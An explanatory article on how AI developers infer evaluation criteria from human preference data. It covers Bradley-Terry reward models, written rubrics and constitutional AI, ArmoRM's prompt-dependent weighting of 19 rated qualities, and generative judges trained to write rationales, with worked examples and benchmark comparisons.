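# Learning evaluation criteria from human preferences

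## What does it mean for criteria to be implicit in preferences?

Learning evaluation criteria from human preferences means inferring the standards people applied when they chose between AI answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these choices in bulk to rank and train models. They record which answer each person preferred but usually not why, and the person often could not have fully explained the choice. *Implicit criteria* are the standards that shape these judgments without anyone having written them down.

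*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes two answers to a request for a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job. The first offers sympathy, reminds him that his worth does not depend on his employment, and suggests coffee that week. The second is breezier, telling him that the company didn't deserve him anyway, that everything happens for a reason and that he shouldn't stress too much. Most people will pick the first at once but take longer to say why, since both messages are friendly, similar in length and free of obvious mistakes. The paper also gives a human critique, which faults the second message for toxic positivity, dismissing the friend's feelings and a lack of empathy. The critique is fair, but it doesn't mention the offer of coffee, which may well have swayed some readers.

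A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the preferred answer. The *annotator* is the person who supplies the label, either a paid data labeler or an ordinary user voting on a website. Developers ask for comparisons because judging answers is easier than writing them. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Comparisons also work where no answer key exists. Lambert's textbook for the course contrasts the question "Who is the president of the United States?" with the question of which of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish is better.

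Many of these labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes its usual three stages. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask annotators which they prefer, and use the choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers as annotators would. In the last stage, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. No annotator needs to read the answers in this stage, so the language model is trained towards whatever standards the reward model has learned.

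Developers can also use an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to evaluate answers. The prompt may contain a *rubric*, a written set of criteria, sometimes with weights or a scoring scheme. If the prompt just asks which answer is better, the standards are hidden again, this time in the judge's model weights, as Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. Hidden standards can still produce high agreement. Mahan and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong language models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts matched one another. That figure doesn't show what the agreement is based on.

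### One score for many standards

Most reward models rest on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

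The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1 higher than B, the probability that A is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%; a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Because the predictions depend only on differences, the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 10 to every answer's score changes none of the predictions.

To train a reward model, developers choose its parameters so that preferred answers come out ahead. For a pair in which annotators preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

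$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over the whole dataset. A reward model that puts the preferred answer 1 ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair, and one that puts it 1 behind incurs 1.31. The push on the score gap is proportional to the probability the model had given to the wrong answer, 27% in the one case and 73% in the other. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes.

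Neither formula has a term for accuracy, warmth or length. In an idealisation from Wang and colleagues, the reward model's single score approximates a weighted sum $w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_K z_K$, where $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are measurable qualities of the answer and $w_k$ is how much the annotator cares about quality $k$. Different weights can produce the same difference in score. Suppose the coffee message beats the breezy one by one unit of empathy and one unit of practical help. It leads by 1 whether the annotator cares only about empathy (with a weight of 1), only about practical help (with a weight of 1), or about both equally (with a weight of one half each). In all three cases, the annotator prefers the coffee message 73% of the time. Collecting more pairs helps distinguish these annotators only if, in some pairs, one message has more empathy without more practical help, or the reverse.

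Real labels have the same gap. In another pair from the paper, on the causes of the French Revolution, a judge model and a human critic both faulted the same answer. The judge called both answers factually correct but preferred the other one for its structure, while the human objected to historical inaccuracies. The label alone doesn't distinguish these two reasons.

The score also reflects things that hardly count as standards. Lambert lists tone, format, length and taste alongside helpfulness and honesty, and adds the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and the framing of the comparison. Some of this does not fit on a single scale. People's preferences drift while they label, and on complex questions they can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The Bradley-Terry model also treats the choices of the 27% who prefer the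 lower-scoring answer as chance variation, though some of these people may hold different standards.

None of this refutes the model, because its defenders make only modest claims for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, in which the score stands for whatever aspects of an answer the annotator was using on the data at hand. The paper does not claim that human values are a single number. Such a score can predict choices well but may not show what they were based on.

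### Criteria listed in advance

An alternative is to write the criteria down first. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model generates and selects answers guided by a predefined set of principles called the "constitution". A doctor who drafts a rubric for marking medical answers does much the same thing on a smaller scale.

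Anyone can read a list of criteria, argue with it and remove a bad item, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. Lists work best for tasks with settled rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of database queries, where correct syntax and efficiency are the obvious things to check. They expect lists to fail in open conversation, role-play and long planning tasks, where the qualities that matter vary from case to case. Someone writing a rubric for comforting messages would surely include empathy but might never think of the coffee. A judge that follows the rubric exactly would then give no credit for the coffee, and the author couldn't tell from its verdicts that a criterion was missing.

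Written principles also need interpreting. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) warn in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that a constitution may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which lets the language model applying it fill the gaps in its own way. Listing a criterion therefore makes it explicit only to the extent that its wording is clear. Xie and colleagues also object that rubrics handwritten by experts scale poorly.

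Criteria learned from choices don't have to be anticipated. If annotators reward an offer of coffee, the data contains that preference even if no one predicted it. But people's choices also reflect habits they would disown. Findeis and colleagues cite studies in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. A reward model can't distinguish such a lapse from a considered standard, because both appear in the data as the same kind of label.

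Wang and colleagues also argue that if most of the winning answers in a dataset happen to be detailed, training may raise the value of detail everywhere, and a reward model may then credit a long mathematical solution for its length instead of its correctness. They conclude that Bradley-Terry reward models suit only surface qualities, such as politeness and style. That conclusion is too strong. Xie and colleagues report that one such model, from the Skywork family, picked the right answer 83.4% of the time on JudgeBench, a test whose labels depend on verifiable correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A model that measured only style would be unlikely to score that high.

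The worry about length has better support. Xie and colleagues reproduce results for a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after training on a Skywork reward model's preferences. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, correcting for length raised the original model's win rate from 33.5% to 36.2% and lowered the trained model's from 44.8% to 41.5%. Part of the gain from training therefore came from length, but the trained model still scored higher than the original after the correction, so it had also learned something else from the reward model's preferences.

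In practice the two approaches overlap, because annotators seldom work without written criteria. Lambert points to the labelling instructions that OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which tell annotators to rank answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Whether annotators follow these criteria or fall back on their own values is an open question, and outsiders mostly cannot check whether the finished model reflects the criteria. A company could recover the criteria implicit in its annotators' preferences and compare them with the ones it asked for.

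### Four things a method might learn

Researchers who try to learn criteria from preferences may be looking for weights on named qualities, the reasons behind a preference in a single case, a reusable written rubric, or statistical dimensions that have no names yet.

Academic peer review offers a plain example of weights. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers in 2024 and 2025 rated each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and also gave an overall rating. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses such reviews to estimate how the separate ratings combine into the overall one. The simplest version is a linear regression:

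$$\text{overall} \approx w_1 \cdot \text{soundness} + w_2 \cdot \text{presentation} + w_3 \cdot \text{contribution} + \text{constant}$$

The conference names the criteria, and the data show only how much weight reviewers give each one relative to the others. If reviewers also favour fashionable topics, no weight will be labelled "fashion", and their preference will change the other weights or add to the error. A 2024 reward model by Haoxiang Wang and colleagues applies the same idea to AI answers.

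The reasons in a single case are quite different. People might reject one of the job-loss messages because it dismisses the friend's distress. That reason explains one verdict but provides no weight to apply to the next pair, where a wrong date might decide the choice. Mahan and colleagues work with reasons for single cases, training a judge model to reason in writing towards the choice that people made.

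A reusable rubric has to hold across many pairs. It might contain the line "prefer the message that acknowledges a loss before offering encouragement", which would apply to bereavements and failed exams as well as lost jobs. Xie and colleagues describe the step from reward model to rubric as a change in what gets optimised. In the Bradley-Terry approach, the parameters are a long string of numbers $\theta$ inside a network:

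$$P_\theta(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,A) - r_\theta(x,B)\big)$$

In theirs, the parameter is a text $R$, which an LLM judge reads along with the two answers:

$$P_R(A \succ B \mid x) = \text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}(A \succ B \mid x, A, B, R)$$

If criteria are implicit in preferences, training is a search for the wording of those criteria that best reproduces the recorded choices. One study derived about 60 criteria from 70 preference pairs and grouped them under five headings. Findeis and colleagues treat a similar problem as compression, looking for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct the original labels. They concede that any such list loses information and that several rubrics may fit the same choices.

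Statistical dimensions, by contrast, are found in the data first and named afterward. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extracts features from preference data without fixing hypotheses beforehand. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that re-expresses the numerical representation of a text as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might distinguish the coffee message from the breezy one, and do the same in thousands of similar pairs, before anyone named it "acknowledges feelings". Across seven datasets, the paper reports a small number of features that people can interpret. The method also distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. For instance, if both answers in every pair were the same length, the choices could not show whether annotators preferred brevity.

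Methods for learning criteria differ in which of these four they recover, and success with one is weak evidence of success with another. For example, a judge model may produce sound reasons for many individual comparisons even though nobody can yet write down the general rubric those reasons imply.

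## Can a reward model learn how much each quality matters?

A reward model that scores an answer on separate qualities needs a rating for each quality and a weight for each rating. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, learned both. Their model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), predicts how an answer would rate on 19 named qualities, which they call objectives, and combines the predictions into one score. ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt, unlike those in the peer-review regression, which were the same for every paper. For example, safety should count a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer but very little when someone wants help with a maths problem.

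Ratings also record how much better one answer is than another, which preference pairs do not. If a rater gives one pair of answers 1 and 5, and another pair 2 and 3, both pairs get the same preference label even though the first gap is four times as large. Developers can also inspect a score that has named parts. If 60% of an answer's score came from its length, they could see that and reduce the weight on length.

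### Predicting 19 ratings

ArmoRM starts from Llama-3 8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters, in a version that four of the paper's five authors, with other colleagues, had already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues removed its output layer. The remaining network, the backbone, turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of 4,096 numbers, $f(x,y)$. They then fitted a linear map $W$ from those numbers to the 19 ratings:

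$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W^{\top} f(x,y) - r \big\|^2$$

Here $r$ is the list of ratings that the answer received in the training data. The backbone's parameters did not change, so this stage was ordinary linear regression and ran on a CPU.

The ratings come from eight datasets that use different scales, so the team rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. Each dataset covers only its own objectives, so no answer has all 19 ratings, and the regression skips the missing ones. Some objectives are near-duplicates. For example, two datasets rate helpfulness, and the team kept both versions because different judges had followed different instructions.

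Many of those judges were AI models:

| Dataset | Rated examples | Objectives | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 200 people in the US |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safe or unsafe | people |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code | LLM judges |
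| Prometheus | 200,000 | one score | not stated |
| Three Argilla datasets | 30,400 | overall quality, a "judge-lm" score, and UltraFeedback's instruction following | not stated |

Six of the 19 objectives use human ratings and ten use AI ratings. The paper doesn't name the raters for the other three. People rated about 11% of the examples, and AI models rated at least half. When UltraFeedback's helpfulness objective gets a large weight, the score depends heavily on GPT-4's helpfulness ratings, which may not match what people want.

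### Taking out verbosity

Most of the 19 ratings rise with verbosity, so any weighted average of them would favour long answers. Before combining them, the team subtracts a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each one:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \operatorname{Corr}(r_i', r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0$$

The team measured Spearman's rank correlation, which compares orderings, on UltraFeedback. With the usual (Pearson) correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be the slope from regressing rating $i$ on verbosity.

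Suppose $\lambda$ for helpfulness is 0.6. A long answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.9 drops to $0.8 - 0.54 = 0.26$. A shorter one with a helpfulness of 0.7 and a verbosity of 0.4 drops only to $0.7 - 0.24 = 0.46$, so it now ranks first.

Subtracting verbosity penalises useful detail along with padding, because a thorough answer is often both longer and better. The correction also removes the correlation only on average over one dataset, so a preference for length could reappear on other kinds of prompt.

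### Letting the prompt set the weights

A second, much smaller network chooses the weights. This is the "mixture-of-experts" of the paper's title, a design in which a gating network decides how much each specialised part counts. The gate takes the backbone's representation of the prompt alone, $f(x)$, passes it through three hidden layers, and outputs 19 weights $g_1(x), \dots, g_{19}(x)$. A final softmax step makes them all non-negative and makes them sum to 1. The score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings:

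$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

An example with two objectives that ignores verbosity can show the effect of the weights. Answer A scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and answer B scores 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.9 on safety.

| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70 | 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58 | A |
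| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.72 = 0.82 | B |

The first set of weights might suit a question about removing a carpet stain, and the second a question about which cleaning products are safe to mix.

Nobody tells the gate which weights are right. It learns them from preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss with one extra parameter, $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

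Each choice narrows the range of plausible weights. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety $1-w$, A leads B by $0.3w - 0.6(1-w) = 0.9w - 0.6$, which is positive only when $w$ is above two thirds. Choosing B therefore pushes $w$ down towards or below that threshold. Pairs with other ratings have other thresholds, and together they narrow the range further. Few prompts recur often enough to be fitted separately, so the gate has to generalise from prompts with similar representations.

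The parameter $\beta$ scales up the differences between scores because they are so small. A's lead of 0.12 in the first row would give it only a 53% chance of being preferred under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, but with $\beta = 10$ the chance is 77%. The team started $\beta$ at 100 and let training adjust it, while the backbone and the 19 rating predictors stayed fixed.

The gate trains on about a million pairs from ten datasets, and humans again labeled only some of them. In the 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, GPT-4's scores determined the winner and loser. On those pairs, the gate learns how GPT-4's ratings of separate qualities relate to GPT-4's own verdict.

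The gate also doesn't take the answers as input, so it applies the same weights to both. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, object to criteria drawn from the prompt alone, because what decides a comparison often becomes clear only when the two answers are side by side. ArmoRM's ratings can reflect some of these differences, since a wrong date should lower an answer's correctness rating. But ArmoRM can't increase the weight on correctness when one of the answers contains a wrong date.

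### Accuracy in 2024 and since

ArmoRM did well at first, scoring 89.0 on *RewardBench* (2024), the standard test at the time. *RewardBench* counts a pair as correct when the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. The Bradley-Terry model that had supplied ArmoRM's backbone scored 83.6, GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge scored 84.2, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3.

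Haoxiang Wang and colleagues credit ArmoRM's gain over the Bradley-Terry model to their design, but ArmoRM also learned from hundreds of thousands of additional ratings and a large collection of pairs, so their comparison can't show that the design was responsible. It would have been fairer to train a single-score model on the same data, or to replace the gate with fixed weights, but they report neither. ArmoRM led the Bradley-Terry model by 11.7 points on difficult chat prompts and by 10.9 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on ordinary chat. The lead on difficult chat is suspect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4's judgments determined the correct answer for some of those prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, and much of ArmoRM's training data consists of such preferences.

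By September 2025 ArmoRM had fallen to 24th on the RewardBench leaderboard, according to a list in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). The top models were by then scoring above 95%, which left little room for differences between their scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor. In most of its tests, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The tests cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers.

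*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ran ArmoRM on this test, on JudgeBench, which has verifiable answers, and on RM-Bench, which checks whether a model can detect differences in content when the worse answer has the more appealing style. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Skill-RM* (2026) report more recent scores.

| Model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
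|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (2024) | 8 billion | 66.5 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 8 billion | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| CAMEL-Reflection (2026) | 14 billion | – | 84.2 | 71.6 |
| Skill-RM (2026) | 27 billion | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

ArmoRM is now well behind, and on JudgeBench it scores less than ten points above chance. The Skywork result is the most informative because that model is the same size as ArmoRM and produces a single Bradley-Terry score. Liu and colleagues achieved it by improving the data, training on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked. They also compared several 27-billion-parameter reward models and found that changing the loss function or architecture gave no consistent gain, though they limit that finding to one model family.

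URM, a later model, is a closer test of the gating idea because it adds attribute ratings and an ArmoRM-style gate to an existing Skywork reward model. Malik and colleagues report that URM scores 73.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 73.1 for the Skywork model underneath it. The 0.8-point gain is small, and some of it may come from URM's extra training data. On this evidence, using named qualities makes little difference to accuracy, so the case for them depends on whether people can learn something from the weights.

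### Reading the weights

An example from ArmoRM's own documentation page shows how hard it can be to learn how much each quality matters. For the question "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?", Haoxiang Wang and colleagues list code complexity as the largest weight, at 0.199, followed by verbosity at −0.109 and UltraFeedback's instruction following at 0.079.

The negative weight is easy to explain. The gate can't produce one itself, but substituting the verbosity correction into the score gives

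$$R = \sum_i g_i\, r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

and the second term subtracts verbosity from the total.

The weight on code complexity is stranger, since the question has nothing to do with code. The regression learned that objective from ratings of code, so on a list of synonyms its output probably reflects some other property of the text that happened to help predict choices. The gate is a neural network with roughly six million parameters, so the reason for the weight can't simply be read from it. The human-rated objectives were more reliable on this example. On HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, the model predicted 2.8 for helpfulness and 2.9 for correctness, and the raters had given both a 3.

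Weights are again hard to tell apart when two objectives are near-duplicates. If two versions of helpfulness almost always agree, a reward model can't learn from the training pairs how to split the weight between them, though the sum of the two weights is more reliable than either one alone.

The main limit of ArmoRM is that it cannot discover a quality missing from its list of 19 objectives. People wrote the list in advance, and the preference pairs determined only the weights. The list does not include empathy or offers of practical help, like the coffee in the message to the friend who lost his job. The backbone may well represent such things, but only 19 numbers per answer reach the final score. As with fashionable topics in the peer-review regression, a preference for the coffee would show up only in the weight of some listed quality, probably helpfulness. Finding unlisted qualities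 takes a different kind of method, such as the statistical ones discussed later.

Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models, to compare ArmoRM with a single-score Skywork model of the same size. For about 695 RewardBench pairs, Nadaf estimated the gap between the two answers' scores at each layer. In the Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, whichever quality the pairs tested. In ArmoRM, this happened earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. The internal components ArmoRM relied on also differed more from one quality to another.

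Nadaf's explanation of these differences, that they reflect ArmoRM's multi-objective design, is doubtful because ArmoRM's backbone was frozen. Learning the 19 objectives left its internal layers the same as those of the Bradley-Terry model it started from. The differences must therefore come from that earlier model or from the direction the library uses to read the layers. By default, that direction is a plain average of the 19 objectives and leaves out the gate. Comparing ArmoRM with the earlier model would help separate these explanations.

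Nadaf also compared two ways of measuring how much each internal component of ArmoRM matters. The first calculates how much the component adds to the final score. The second swaps the component's activity between the preferred and the rejected answer and measures how much the score changes. The two rankings of components were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.027, so the score may not depend on a component that seems to contribute a lot to it. The test used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities. If the result holds more widely, a developer can calculate exactly how ArmoRM combined its 19 ratings and still not know what in the network produced any of them.

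### Weighting criteria drafted from the choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) applies the weighting idea to the narrower question of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them, and it relaxes the fixed list of qualities. In the study, 87 people supplied their own ChatGPT queries and personal memories, then compared two answers to each query. The same language model wrote both answers, one with access to the memories and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without them 41.9% of the time.

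To get criteria, the researchers showed a language model ten labelled comparisons at a time and asked for ten dimensions that could explain the choices. Five rounds produced about fifty proposals, which a further pass merged into twelve features. Only three concern memory. The others cover qualities such as length, headings and whether the answer commits to a recommendation. The choices thus influenced the list of features as well as their weights, although the list could include only features that the language model proposed.

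The weights come from a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{memory answer preferred}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j x_j\Big)$$

Most of the features $x_j$ measure how the two answers differ. A few describe the situation, such as how relevant the retrieved memories are to the query, so the prediction can change with the prompt without a gating network.

The researchers tested the model on the 291 pairs in which people had called one answer much better. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices, always for participants whose data it had not seen. Always picking the answer without memories would have scored 55.0%, and an LLM judge with the written criteria but no learned weights scored 59.6%. There was little room to do better, since people were not much more consistent with themselves. When ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later, they picked the same side in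 73.9% of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference, though that figure rests on only 46 judgments.

The gap between 59.6% and 72.8% suggests that knowing the criteria is of limited use without knowing how much each one matters. However, part of the gap arose because the judge's instructions discouraged it from preferring an answer merely for being longer, while these participants tended to choose longer answers. The two largest regression weights were for more headings (0.646) and greater length (0.571), ahead of the relevance of the memories (0.386) and whether the memories justified the answer's assumptions about the user (0.323). Unwarranted assumptions had a weight of −0.201. Accuracy fell to 62.5% with only the three memory features and to 67.0% with only the other nine.

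ArmoRM's designers decided beforehand that verbosity should not count and subtracted it. The memory study kept length in and measured its weight. This shows more about how people chose, but not whether they liked length itself or the extra content in longer answers, and a regression on 291 pairs can't easily separate the two. A developer who distrusts the weight on headings could set it to zero before using the score as a reward. It is unknown how an assistant trained on such a score would behave, because the study left that experiment for later work.

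## Can a model learn the reasons behind human choices?

Someone who rejects the breezy message to the friend who lost his job has a reason, but a reward model's score can't express it, even when the score has 19 named parts. A *generative reward model* might be able to. It is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, usually writes out its reasoning, called a *rationale*, and then names the better answer. Nobody has to list the criteria beforehand, because a rationale can include anything that words can describe, such as an offer of coffee.

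An LLM judge can give reasons for its verdicts when its prompt asks for them. In 2024, Mahan and colleagues trained such a judge to match a record of preferences. The record didn't include reasons, so a language model had to supply them.

### Four ways to train the judge

The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. In the formulas below, $\pi_\phi$ is the judge, $r$ is a rationale, and $I$ is the recorded choice, "A" or "B".

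The simplest variant, GenRM, has no rationale. The judge outputs one letter, and training raises the probability of the recorded one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GenRM}} = -\log \pi_\phi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, the judge reads both answers together and doesn't score them separately, so it can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. But it doesn't provide any written reasons for its choices.

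Another variant, STaR-Rationalizer, uses rationales written with the answer known. The team gave a language model the recorded choice and asked it to explain why that answer was better. They then trained the judge to write the same explanation and verdict without seeing the choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rationalizer}} = -\log \pi_\phi(r \mid x, y_1, y_2) - \log \pi_\phi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2, r)$$

The other two variants adapt the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022 for problems that need step-by-step reasoning. The judge writes its own rationale and verdict for each pair without access to the recorded choice. STaR-SFT (supervised fine-tuning) then trains the judge only on the rationales that led to the recorded choice, using the same loss as STaR-Rationalizer. The team split each dataset into thirds and ran this procedure on each third in turn,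 using the latest version of the judge.

Checking a rationale by its final answer is a weaker filter for preferences than for mathematics, because a faulty comparison of two answers still picks the right one by luck half the time, while a faulty derivation seldom ends in the right number. Suppose a judge reasons soundly about half of the pairs, always matching the recorded choice, and guesses on the rest. It will match 75% of the choices, and a third of the rationales that pass the filter will be lucky guesses.

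STaR-DPO also learns from the rationales that STaR-SFT throws away. It pairs a rationale and verdict that matched the record, $(r_w, I_w)$, with a rationale and verdict that did not, $(r_l, I_l)$, and applies direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method for training a language model on preferences without a separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(I_w, r_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(I_w, r_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(I_l, r_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(I_l, r_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\right)$$

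Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the judge, and $\beta$, which the team set to 1, controls how heavily the loss weights changes from that copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the matching rationale and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.22. This is again the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to rationales instead of answers.

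### Two ocean animals

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins."

The untrained judge compared responses A and B on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and chose B because it was more detailed. The STaR-DPO judge also found B more detailed, but noted that the user had asked for two species and B named three, and chose A. Mahan and colleagues count A as correct.

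The trained judge's reasoning is better but still flawed, because it also criticises A for mentioning only two examples, which is what the user asked for. The prompt for both judges listed the six qualities above and said to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, so the trained judge did not discover the criterion that decided the case. In this example, training changed which of the supplied criteria determined the verdict.

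### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The team trained judges on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs on general requests. They tested the judges on held-out pairs from the same set and on RewardBench, which none of the judges had trained on. For judges that write rationales, the verdict is a majority vote over 32 sampled rationales.

| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reasoning | 52.3% | 60.6% |
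| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | about 73–74% | below 78.9% |
| GenRM | about 73–74% | 78.9% |
| STaR-Rationalizer | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% |

The paper gives two RewardBench scores for the untrained judge with reasoning, so STaR-DPO's gain there was roughly four to seven points, depending on which is the baseline. On familiar pairs, writing reasons was no better than using a plain Bradley-Terry score. STaR-DPO's final version scored only 72.1% on UltraFeedback without the vote, which requires 32 rationales for every comparison.

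The differences were larger after training on UltraInteract, a collection of multi-step problems in mathematics, coding and logic. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, the Bradley-Terry model scored about 94% and STaR-DPO 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning tasks, STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, GenRM scored 70.8%, and Bradley-Terry scored below chance. GenRM and Bradley-Terry had learned the training pairs best, but on these unfamiliar problems they did worse than the untrained judge, which scored 76.6%. On RewardBench's other categories, STaR-DPO scored 75.0%, slightly below the untrained judge's 78.0%.

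STaR-SFT's failure on UltraFeedback suggests that the rejected rationales mattered. STaR-SFT trained the judge to imitate only rationales it could already write, so the judge learned little. STaR-DPO also used the rejected rationales, as examples of what to avoid.

STaR-Rationalizer matched STaR-DPO on familiar pairs, but its RewardBench score fell with each round of training, from 75.8% to 69.5% on UltraFeedback and from 68.6% to 58.2% on UltraInteract. Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations were unlike anything the judge would write itself, so it could reproduce them on familiar pairs but made mistakes on new ones. Their other experiments support this. When GPT-4 wrote all the rationales for STaR-SFT, the judge scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback, lower than with no training. When GPT-4 wrote only the first round and the judge wrote the rest, it scored 71.7%.

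Another possibility is that a judge trained on explanations of a known answer picks a winner early and then writes a rationale to support it. In the last round on UltraInteract, voting over 32 rationales changed STaR-Rationalizer's accuracy by less than half a point on either test, but raised STaR-DPO's by nearly five points on both. The small change for STaR-Rationalizer may mean that its verdicts hardly depended on the rationales it wrote, although consistent errors could produce the same pattern.

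### Whose reasons were they?

None of the four variants produces a reusable rubric. The ocean-animals rationale applies an exact-count criterion to one pair of responses, but it doesn't show how much exactness should matter when a user asks for "a few" animals.

Training also never checks the rationale itself. It counts a rationale as good if the verdict after it matches the recorded choice, so choosing the coffee message for its punctuation earns the same credit as choosing it for the coffee. At best, training shows that a rationale helped predict a choice.

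The choices were not made by humans either. UltraInteract covers problems where correctness matters more than taste. Mahan and colleagues describe their method as matching human preference judgments, but GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so on that dataset the method learned to match GPT-4's judgments. This makes it more striking that GPT-4's rationales did not help a smaller judge predict the labels, since the rationales and labels came from the same model family.

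The experiments are good evidence that a reasoning judge can transfer what it learns to new kinds of problems, but they provide little evidence about whether it can learn what people care about.

### Longer reasoning on human choices

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) used HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with people's preferences, the strength of each preference and a written justification. The justifications let them compare a judge trained on people's own reasons with judges trained on a model's reasons.

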